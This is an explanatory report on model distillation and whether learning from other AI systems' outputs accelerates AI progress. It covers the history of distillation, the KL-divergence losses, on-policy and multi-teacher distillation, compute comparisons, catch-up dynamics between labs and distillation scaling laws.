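# Does learning from other AI systems' outputs speed up AI progress?

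## What the claim says and what would count as faster progress

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced the method under that name at Google in 2015. Vinyals recalls in Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* that researchers then often combined several models, and the three wanted the same performance from one model that cost less to run. Developers now also distil their own large models into small ones, train new models on text that older models wrote and, sometimes against the owner's terms of service, train on the answers of a competitor's model.

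Some researchers and executives think competition drives AI developers to learn from each other's systems, and that this makes AI as a whole advance faster. Others think it mostly helps developers who are behind keep up. The two groups often mean different things by "faster", and distinguishing these meanings resolves much of the disagreement.

### How developers train a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are typically words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers, often many billions, that determine its behaviour) to make the token that actually came next at each position more probable. In July 2024, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared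 this to a closed-book exam in reciting arbitrary passages of the internet from their first few words. He considers it wasteful because demonstrations of thinking in ordinary text are mixed with facts that the model has to memorise.

A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. In one part of this stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example answers and trains the model to reproduce them, again by next-token prediction. These datasets are tiny compared with the pretraining text, but they have grown quickly. Stanford Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3 (2025) had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, according to the RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*. Other models wrote the answers in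 both datasets.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model tries a task, usually many times, a reward marks the attempts that succeeded, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the compute. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, points out in his newsletter Interconnects, in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, that another model's text cannot replace these attempts.

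All of this uses compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, testing and running models. Compute is the industry's scarce input, and labs have very unequal amounts of it. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A lab uses most of its compute for experiments and a smaller part for the final training run.

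A teacher can be used at several of these stages. The simplest case is supervised fine-tuning, where the teacher's answers replace answers that people would otherwise have to write. The term "teacher" originally referred to a bigger model. But in Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey of this year's technical reports, the teachers are usually copies of one base model, the same size as the student, each trained further in a single field such as mathematics or code.

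### The argument in four premises

The claim that models speed up AI by learning from one another needs four premises.

1. A model's outputs transfer capability for less than it cost to create that capability.
2. Models can improve on what they learn, and do not only copy it.
3. The improvements compound, so that each generation's gains help to produce further gains in the next.
4. Competition spreads the improvements between labs and raises effort at the frontier, which is the highest capability any model has reached at a given date.

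Cheap transfer alone only spreads capabilities the leader already has. If student models can also improve on what they learn, they add new capabilities, but perhaps only once. For progress to accelerate, those improvements would have to compound. Without competition to spread them between companies, each lab would learn only from its own models, which is a different and narrower claim than that labs learn from one another.

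Hardly anyone asserts all four together. The most complete short statement may be a reader's comment under Lambert's article. The commenter says that Chinese developers publish their methods and models, so Anthropic's engineers can learn from them in turn, and that this exchange is "one of the keys to the rapid progress being made" in AI. The commenter compares it to the early computer industry, where people changed jobs and took what they knew with them.

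Better-known versions of the claim cover only part of it. Karpathy describes a "staircase of improvement" in which one model helps to generate the training data for the next. He says models have to get larger before they can get smaller, because developers need the large ones to rewrite the training material into a better form. The end result would be a "perfect training set", good enough that even GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, would be strong by 2024 standards if trained on it. The pseudonymous essayist gwern (2025) made a similar argument about o1, the first OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. He wrote that much of the point of such a model is to produce training data for its successor. When o1 reaches a right answer after several dead ends, the developer can cut the dead ends and train the next model on the clean version. Both men describe improvement that compounds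 along one line of models, and neither argument depends on a rival developer.

*The Single-Multi Evolution Loop* (Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental version with several models. The models collaborate on answers, each one then distils from the group's outputs, and the improved models collaborate again. This is closer to mutual learning, though the models are cooperating within a single project.

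The competitive part of the claim appears mostly in politics. On 24 July 2026 a group of companies and associations, including Microsoft, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, against restrictions on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The signatories defend distillation as part of "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies", a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) singled out as the letter's one surprise. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter on X with the comment that open models "accelerate innovation and diffusion" (Fortune, 2026). Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend and Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The letter is lobbying, and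 several signatories sell chips or open models. Huang's comment also combines innovation, which produces something nobody had, with diffusion, which gives followers what leaders already have, and the two may have little to do with each other.

The exchange runs in more than one direction, whatever its effect. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how American developers have built products on top of Chinese open models. Thinking Machines, an American lab, pretrained its Inkling model independently, then started supervised fine-tuning with data from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That example comes from Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, written by investors who want a legal market for using one model's outputs to train another. They say a stronger teacher lets a lab learn some of what it would otherwise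 have to discover at greater expense.

### Who disputes it

Few people dispute that learning from another model's outputs is a cheap way to gain capabilities. Anthropic, the most prominent company not to sign the letter, accused three Chinese labs in February 2026 of illicitly distilling its Claude models, and complained that competitors can acquire capabilities this way "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them. People who accept this still disagree about what it leads to.

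Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the most careful sceptical case. A lab with little compute can try to out-innovate the leaders, replicate their innovations, or train on their models' outputs, which is called distillation. Only its own innovations give it a chance of overtaking them, while replication and distillation mainly help it catch up. Epoch guesses, weakly and on patchy evidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. Epoch asks throughout whether a technique helps labs with little compute more than labs with a lot, because a technique that helps both equally leaves the gap unchanged.

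Epoch's test is right for judging which lab will win, but not for judging how fast AI progresses. A technique that doubled every lab's efficiency would leave the gaps between labs unchanged, so Epoch could rightly call it irrelevant to competition, even though every lab would progress faster. One can therefore accept Epoch's whole argument and still believe that learning from other systems' outputs speeds up AI progress. But the argument does weaken the common inference that if followers are gaining quickly, the field must be accelerating.

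Lambert is doubtful for a different reason. His mid-2026 *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance and supervised fine-tuning for less. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* takes much the same view of how long distillation will matter, predicting that an end to it would set some Chinese labs back temporarily.

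JS Denain of Epoch AI examined what OpenAI and Anthropic had published about AI accelerating their own research. In an interview (Lambert, 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*), he said he did not find it "super strong evidence" of imminent self-sustaining acceleration, but he takes the possibility seriously and thinks it is worth tracking.

The Trump administration's objection concerns competition. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, called legitimate distillation a vital part of the AI ecosystem. In a passage excerpted in Gizmodo's *What Is AI Model Distillation?*, he condemned industrial-scale distillation that aims to "systematically undermine American research and development". If he is right about the effect, copying reduces effort at the frontier, contrary to the fourth premise that it increases effort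 there.

Learning from another system's outputs is different from combining what copies of the same model have learned. Hinton's 2023 lecture abstract, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, points out that thousands of identical digital models can each study different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their parameters. He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. But this method requires copies of exactly the same model. He called learning by mimicking another system's outputs "slow and painful". Competing labs with closed models can only use this slower method to learn from each other's systems.

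### Three senses of progress

"AI progress got faster" can mean that the frontier is rising more quickly, that followers are catching up to it, or that a given capability is getting cheaper. A single event may cause one of these without the others.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American models on some benchmarks, at a reportedly much lower cost. A follower had caught up and a capability had become cheaper, but the frontier had not advanced. The response from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is often cited as evidence that competition spurs the leader. The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'* reports that he found it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and added, "we will pull up some releases." Pulling up a release gives the public earlier access to a model that the lab already has,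 or nearly has. The frontier moves faster only if the research behind later models also speeds up.

AI progress looks most dramatic when measured by cost. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

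The decline behind this average slows over time. Just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, the price of that performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year; two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one offering a capability, until competition and better technology erode that premium. Part of the early drop may therefore be a shrinking profit margin. Nils Lehr, a reader of their post, raised the related concern that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so prices may have fallen further than costs.

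These figures don't show how much of the decline comes from distillation. Training a small model on a large one's outputs is an obvious way to get an old score for less money, but better chips and algorithms also lower the price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year and attributes it to competition, hardware and algorithms together. The 13-fold figure doesn't prove that mutual learning accelerates AI, because it combines the effects of all these causes. It also covers only scores that some model had already reached, so it doesn't measure how soon any model reaches a higher one.

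### A one-off gain and a faster rate

Of the senses of faster progress, catching up is the easiest to mistake for a faster frontier. Suppose, for example, a leading lab's models gain 12 points a year on some capability index, or one point a month. A follower is 10 months behind, so it scores 10 points lower. It then starts to distil from the leader, and over the next year its lag shrinks to 4 months.

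| | Leader | Follower without distillation | Follower with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| After one year | 112 | 102 | 108 |
| After two years | 124 | 114 | 120 |

Distillation gives the follower a jump of 6 points, so it gains 18 points in the first year while the leader gains 12. Someone who watched only the follower would conclude that progress had sharply accelerated. In the second year the follower gains 12, like everyone else. The leader would have gained 12 points in each year even without a follower.

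If the leader improves at a steady *r* points a year and the follower lags by *d* years, the follower is *r* × *d* points behind and improves at *r* × (1 − the rate at which *d* is changing). With *r* at 12 and the lag shrinking by half a year per year, the follower improves at 12 × 1.5, or 18 points a year. Its speed returns to *r* once the lag stops shrinking. The lag can't shrink forever, because the follower is only 4 points behind after the jump and can gain at most those 4 points on the leader by catching up further.

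A stable lag may also hide how much the follower's progress depends on the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide the capabilities of Chinese models into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation and other channels. They then ask what would happen to the gap if American labs slowed down. To the extent that the follower's progress is derived, it would slow down too. A follower whose progress is derived does not speed up the frontier, even if it stays close behind.

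The frontier speeds up only if *r* rises, and the jump in the table doesn't change *r*.

The leader might be learning from model outputs too. Lambert notes that frontier labs keep some models for internal use only, to generate training data. If 3 of the leader's 12 points each year came from this, and nothing else could have supplied them, the frontier would rise by only 9 points a year without it. Learning from outputs would then make progress a third faster, but the line on the chart would still be straight, since progress can be faster than it would otherwise be without compounding from year to year. For the line to bend upwards, in the terms of *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement*, each unit of better AI that goes in has to bring more than one unit of improvement out.

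The follower might also help the leader advance. With a lag of 4 months instead of 10, its researchers are working on more recent problems and may find things that the leader missed. If they find 2 points' worth of improvements every year and the leader adopts them, the frontier rises by 14 points a year. If they do this only once, the frontier gains an extra 2 points and then continues at its previous rate. Epoch AI acknowledges that labs with a lot of compute can copy labs with less, especially when those labs publish their models, and it credits DeepSeek with real algorithmic inventions. It also observes that many of the most notable innovations, such as reasoning models and the modern form of the language model, came from the organisations with the most compute. This suggests that followers are likely to contribute something to the frontier, but less likely to contribute a lot.

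A third possibility is that the leader changes its effort because a follower is close behind. More effort largely means more compute, and research speed rises less than proportionally with compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart but does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research can't be split perfectly into parallel tasks. If points on the index rose in proportion to research speed, a leader that responded to the follower by multiplying its research compute by 3.5 would go from 12 points a year to about 23. A leader that cut its research budget because imitators were reducing its returns would slow down, also less than proportionally. Parrack also distinguishes the lead from the speed, since distillation or theft could wipe out much of a lead overnight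 without reducing the compute that sets the leader's pace.

Finally, the fall in cost might speed up research. When last year's capability costs a thirteenth as much, the same budget buys thirteen times as much of it for writing training data, checking answers or running routine experiments. This raises *r* only if a shortage of work at that level limits progress on next year's model. If progress depends instead on an idea that no existing model can supply, or on a training run that requires all of the lab's chips, the extra capability may change very little.

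## How one model learns from another's outputs

The first of the four premises is that training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) transfers capability for less than it cost to create. The savings depend on what the student has access to. A lab that uses its own model as the teacher can train the student on the teacher's probability for every possible next token, and can have the teacher score the student's own writing. A customer of a paid service usually gets only finished text.

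### Soft targets

Rich Caruana and his collaborators had compressed groups of models into single ones before Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), at Google, named the method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The Google researchers worked with image and speech classifiers, which give every possible label a probability. Ordinary training uses only the correct label, but they argued that the probabilities of the wrong labels are informative too. For a photo of a BMW, a good classifier may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times greater than it gives "carrot". A student model that learns these proportions learns which things resemble each other. They called the teacher model's probabilities soft targets, and the single correct label a hard target.

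A very confident teacher makes the proportions difficult to learn. It might give a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and numbers that small have almost no influence on training. The remedy is a setting called temperature. The model computes a raw score *z* for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of label *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

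The temperature *T* is normally 1, and raising it brings the probabilities closer together. At a temperature of 20, a label that was a millionth as probable as the most probable label becomes half as probable, and one that was a billionth as probable becomes about a third as probable. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and goes back to 1 afterwards.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the large teacher network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when it trained on the correct labels alone, and 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's soft targets. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student still recognised about 87% of the threes in the test set, and 98.6% after they adjusted one parameter, using the test set, to correct its tendency to predict "3" too rarely. Its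 only information about threes came from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

### Two losses and one token

A language model's next token is also a choice among labels, though from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. To train on it, developers need a loss, a single number for how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. If *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's, then, summing over all tokens:

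Forward KL = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

Reverse KL = Σ *q* × ln(*q* / *p*)

Forward and reverse KL divergence are both zero when the student and teacher assign the same probability to every token. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalizes the student most for rarely producing tokens the teacher often produces. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it penalizes the student most for often producing tokens the teacher rarely produces.

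Suppose a text begins "The bridge is" and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Contribution to forward KL | Contribution to reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 | −0.1682 |
| open | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 | 0.1216 |
| old | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.085 | 0.092 |

The totals, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), are close because the two models already assign similar probabilities. The choice of loss matters more when a student is too small to match its teacher.

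Suppose the teacher gives 49% to each of two good continuations and 2% to a bad one. A narrow student gives 96% to one good continuation and 2% to each of the others, while a broad student gives 30% to each good continuation and 40% to the bad one. Under forward KL, the broad student has the lower loss, 0.42 against 1.24, because the narrow student gives only 2% to a continuation the teacher would write about half the time. Under reverse KL, the narrow student has the lower loss, 0.58 against 0.90, because the broad student writes the bad continuation 40% of the time. For a model that has to produce one long, correct answer, a narrow range of good options is usually better than a wide range that includes bad ones, which explains why most of the recent methods use reverse KL.

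### What a customer can see

When the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities with forward KL, each step moves the student's raw score for every token in proportion to *p* − *q*. In the bridge example, the score for "closed" goes up by 0.2 units, and the scores for "open" and "old" each go down by 0.1.

A customer sees only the word that the teacher wrote. That word is "closed" seven times in ten, and the update then raises "closed" by 0.5, which is the right direction but too far. One time in ten the word is "old", and the update raises "old" by 0.8 and lowers "closed" by 0.5, even though the teacher gives "old" the lowest probability of the three words. On average, the updates are exactly those that the full probabilities would give. Training on sampled text therefore has the same objective as training on the full probabilities, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy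 Distillation*.

The customer's training is less efficient because three examples in ten push the student away from the teacher's most probable word, and it takes many examples for these errors to cancel. Long texts almost never repeat a context exactly, so the student has to average across contexts that are only similar. Hinton and colleagues gave the same reason for expecting soft targets to work with much less data.

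A lab can train on a teacher model's text without access to the model itself, but training on its probabilities requires that access, as Hugging Face notes. Anyone can get both from an open-weight model. A rival learning from a closed model generally has to use the text, which is the less efficient signal.

### Students trained on written text

Text alone can still transfer a lot of ability. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to generate 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six smaller open models on them, without reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the share of problems each model solved at the first attempt on AIME 2024, an American high-school math competition.

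| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Student from Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |
| Student from Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Student from Llama | 8 billion | 50.4% |
| Student from Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Student from Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Student from Llama | 70 billion | 70.0% |
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored within about 7 points of a teacher roughly 20 times its size. It also did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama student, so the choice of starting model mattered as well as size. DeepSeek then tried to get the same result without a teacher by running more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but that model reached only 47.0%.

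The smallest student learned competition mathematics from R1's examples much better than it learned science. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on the mathematics exam AIME, 28.9% to 9.3%, but lost to it on the science exam GPQA Diamond, 33.8% to 49.9%.

Newer students soon passed these scores. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (May 2025) lists Alibaba's distilled 4-billion-parameter model at 73.8%, slightly above DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, and its 8-billion-parameter model at 76.0%. Another 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 86% after DeepSeek trained it on outputs from an updated R1. These students started from better pretrained models than the earlier ones, so better distillation accounts for only part of the improvement.

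### On-policy distillation

A student model trained on text that the teacher wrote sees only situations that the teacher gets into. When the student later writes its own answer, it may make an early mistake that the teacher would not have made. Its training did not cover what to do next, so it makes further mistakes. The problem gets worse as answers get longer.

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write, in four steps.

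1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the answer and computes how probable it finds each token, given the tokens before it.
3. Each token gets the score ln *p* − ln *q*, which is positive if the teacher finds it more probable than the student did.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable.

If the student continues "The bridge is" with "old", the score is ln(0.1 / 0.2), or −0.69. If it writes "closed", the score is +0.34. The average score over everything the student might write is −0.092, the negative of the reverse KL. The teacher only scores existing text, which it can do in a single pass, while the smaller student does the slow work of writing token by token.

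Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text.

A model learns faster when a teacher model scores every token of its answer than when reinforcement learning gives the whole answer a single pass-or-fail reward. That reward contains at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, so the model has to make many attempts before training can separate the steps that mattered from those that didn't. A teacher that scores a 10,000-token answer supplies 10,000 numbers, one for each token the model chose.

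It doesn't teach 10,000 times faster, because the scores are very unequal. In *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation*, Ko, Abdali and colleagues (2026) found that most tokens get a score near zero, while a few very large penalties can dominate training and suppress plausible reasoning. By controlling where and how strongly the teacher's scores apply, they got comparable results with as little as a twelfth of the samples that other recent methods needed. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that the scores become less reliable further into an answer, and that instability begins at the late tokens and spreads backwards. They doubt that the method, as it stands, will work for very long tasks, the kind developers now most want agents to do.

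On-policy distillation can also transfer habits without any reward for them. In July 2026 LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* described an experiment in which a Qwen3.5 model was the student and a copy of it was the teacher. The copy had learned through reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems with much shorter reasoning. The student trained only on the teacher's scores, with the reward for correct answers set to zero. Its answers shrank from about 18,600 tokens to between 5,500 and 6,700 in most later rounds, and its accuracy on new problems rose from 84.6% to 89.5%.

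### How much compute it saves

The Qwen team made the best-known direct comparison of reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on a teacher's text and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). On-policy distillation from a stronger teacher raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, about a tenth as many. Distillation also raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left that share unchanged.

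Thinking Machines Lab tried to replicate the result in October 2025. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 prompts answered by another model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 training steps. They did not run the alternatives they compared it with. They extrapolated from their own results to estimate that ordinary fine-tuning would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, and they judged that the Qwen team's reinforcement learning had used roughly as much compute as that.

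Fine-tuning a student on a teacher's written answers would reportedly take 9 to 30 times as much computation as on-policy distillation, depending on whether the teacher has already written the answers. On-policy distillation took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, split almost equally between teacher and student. Training the student on 2 million existing answers would take about 1.5 × 10²¹, or 9 times as many. If the teacher first has to write those answers, the total is 4.9 × 10²¹, or 30 times as many. In GPU hours, the saving with existing answers is closer to 18 times, because chips can do the teacher's scoring in parallel very efficiently. These figures for fine-tuning are extrapolated, and the comparison with reinforcement learning is even less exact. The Qwen team's measured tenfold saving is more reliable.

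In a separate experiment, Thinking Machines Lab compared the two methods from the same starting point. It trained a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps. Because it also used shorter training texts and smaller batches, teaching the copy took 50 to 100 times less compute than the reinforcement learning. The copy could learn most of the improvement from a single mathematics problem if it attempted the problem 5,120 times and the teacher scored every attempt.

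More recent work shows a smaller advantage and some failures. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) describes a variant of on-policy distillation that raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 from 10% to above 41% in 150 updates. Reinforcement learning reached about 25% in the same number of updates and 35% after 240. In the same paper, plain on-policy distillation collapsed midway through training on a set of logic puzzles and never fully recovered. On-policy distillation also requires agents to act in a live environment throughout training, whereas training on recorded teacher text needs no new interaction (*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, 2026).

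These savings don't count the compute used to train the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute searching for strategies that work, and that a student can skip the search and learn only the final strategy. The teacher still has to do that search. In the 70-step experiment, training the teacher and the copy together took slightly more compute than training the teacher alone. The first premise therefore holds well for the second model to acquire a skill, but the first model still needs as much compute as before.

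### Merging specialists in 2026

The teacher and student models often come from the same lab. Reinforcement learning in one field tends to damage a model's skills in others, which developers call the see-saw effect. To avoid this, many labs now train a separate specialist model for each field, then distil them all into one.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that Xiaomi named multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi first fine-tuned a general model, then used reinforcement learning to train specialists from it in fields such as search, coding, mathematics and safety. The general model then wrote answers in every field, and the specialist for each field scored them.

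| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

Xiaomi says the method avoids the usual trade-offs, and the results in mathematics and programming support this. But in web research the student gained less than a third of the improvement its best teacher could have provided, and it got worse at creative writing, where its best teacher was an earlier version of itself.

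DeepSeek relies on the method even more heavily, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using it to merge more than ten specialists. Most earlier systems scored the student using only the teacher's probability for the token the student had written, which takes little computation but gives a noisy estimate. In the bridge example, the true reverse KL is 0.092, but the estimate from one word is −0.34, 0.41 or 0.69, depending on the word. DeepSeek found that such noise often made training unstable, so it compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. With more than 100,000 tokens and over ten teachers, storing those probabilities would take too much space. DeepSeek instead saves the last internal result each teacher computes before the probabilities, then recomputes the probabilities from it during training.

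Other developers use fewer token probabilities than DeepSeek does. *Motif 3* (2026) merges seven specialists using only the probability of the written token. *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses the teacher's 32 most probable tokens, and forward KL instead of reverse. Li and colleagues found that in successful runs, a small set of tokens that both models rank highly holds 97% to 99% of the probability. Training on those tokens alone worked as well as training on a larger selection. DeepSeek's whole-vocabulary scoring may be safer, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

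Using more teachers adds little to the compute needed to score answers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists, with each prompt going to exactly one of them, so the total compute for scoring depends on the number of answers, not the number of teachers. Training the twelve specialists takes additional compute.

For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA merged a first group of specialists, trained new specialists starting from the merged model, and then merged again. It first fine-tuned one of the specialists, for general reasoning, on 40 billion tokens, more than nine-tenths of them generated by DeepSeek's V4 models. That specialist scored 85.4 on Apex Shortlist, a set of very hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.9 for the student model it started from and 85.5 for DeepSeek's own model. The specialist then served as a teacher whose probabilities helped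 train NVIDIA's final model, so the final model learned indirectly from DeepSeek's text.

Merging worked poorly at first when a specialist's training differed a lot from the student's. According to NVIDIA, the student wrote answers unlike anything the specialist would write, so the specialist's scores were of little use. A brief round of fine-tuning on the specialist's training data made the two models similar enough for merging to work. *MOPD* (2026), a later study of the method, reports a more extreme case where a stronger mathematics teacher from outside the student's lineage made training unstable and, in one variant, destroyed the student's mathematical ability.

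Multi-teacher distillation is popular, but it is not settled whether it beats simpler methods. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that it can fail to recover some teachers' skills, depending on the student's starting point. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a comparison in which carefully tuned training on the teachers' written text worked as well as multi-teacher distillation. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used multi-teacher distillation for one of its next two models but not the other.

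Zhipu AI uses distillation to restore skills that its GLM-5 model lost during training. The model went through several rounds of reinforcement learning in sequence, and each round could erode what it had learned before. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a last stage in which copies of the model saved at the end of earlier rounds act as teachers. Because the teacher scores every token, the model needs only one attempt per prompt, not a group of attempts to compare.

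Thinking Machines Lab measured this kind of repair on a small scale. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on company documents raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B brought instruction-following back up to 83%. The model kept its new knowledge, scoring 41% on the company questions.

### Sharing weights and sharing outputs

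A lab that owns several copies of one model can also pool the changes to their parameters, or weights. Hinton pointed to this in 2023 as the advantage of digital minds, and his 2015 paper describes an early working version. Google had trained an image classifier for about six months on 100 million pictures, with many replicas working on different batches at the same time. Each replica computed how its batch would change the parameters and sent the result to a central server. The server combined the changes and sent back new values, so every replica learned from pictures it had never processed.

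Identical copies of a model can pass on far more information by sharing changes to their weights than by exchanging text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so an answer of 10,000 tokens carries at most about 20 kilobytes. A full set of changes to a 32-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, is 64 gigabytes, roughly 3 million times as much. Much of that data is redundant, so the ratio overstates the difference in useful knowledge, but Hinton is plainly right that identical copies can share much more this way. A teacher model's full probabilities, with 100,000 numbers for every token, carry an amount somewhere in between.

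Pooling works in Google's system because the replicas keep returning to the same parameters. The parameters of specialists that have trained separately for a long time match less well. Averaging them can disrupt structures that each specialist has developed, so that a gain in one field causes a loss in another, according to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) also describes averaging as less reliable for large language models, and uses it only to give the student a better starting point before distillation. Labs therefore often combine specialists through their outputs, even when they own all of them and trained them from the same base model.

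Learning from another model's outputs can be faster than learning alone, as when a student needs 10 steps to learn what took its teacher 70. Hinton calls it "slow and painful", and it is slow compared with replicas that synchronise constantly. If a lab publishes its model's weights, rivals don't need to learn from outputs. They can copy everything the model has learned at once and continue training from there, but the original lab gets their improvements only if they publish too.

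## What limits a student, and when it surpasses its teacher

The second premise is that models can improve on what they learn. Most distilled models end up somewhat behind their teachers, but Xiaomi's merged model scored slightly higher than its best specialist teachers in mathematics and programming. So it can't be a general rule that a student at best matches its teacher, as a common objection holds on the grounds that training only rewards the student for resembling the teacher.

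Beating the teacher also doesn't prove that the teaching helped. A large model that learns from a small one may finish far ahead just because it is larger, even if the teaching made it worse. For AI progress, it matters more whether the student ends up better than it would have with the same compute and no teacher.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of text it trains on. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) produced one for students. They pretrained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from their teachers' probabilities for each next token. The researchers then measured every model's loss on real text. Lower loss is better, and a model that typically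 gives the actual next token a probability of 10% has a loss of about 2.3.

In simplified form, the law is:

student's loss = teacher's loss + *g* × (*A* / *N*ᵃ + *B* / *D*ᵇ)ᶜ

Here *N* is the student's number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens it learns from, and *A*, *B*, *a*, *b* and *c* are positive constants. The factor *g* is also positive, and depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could have achieved by ordinary training. The law's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses. The teacher's size and training data mattered only through their effect on the teacher's own loss.

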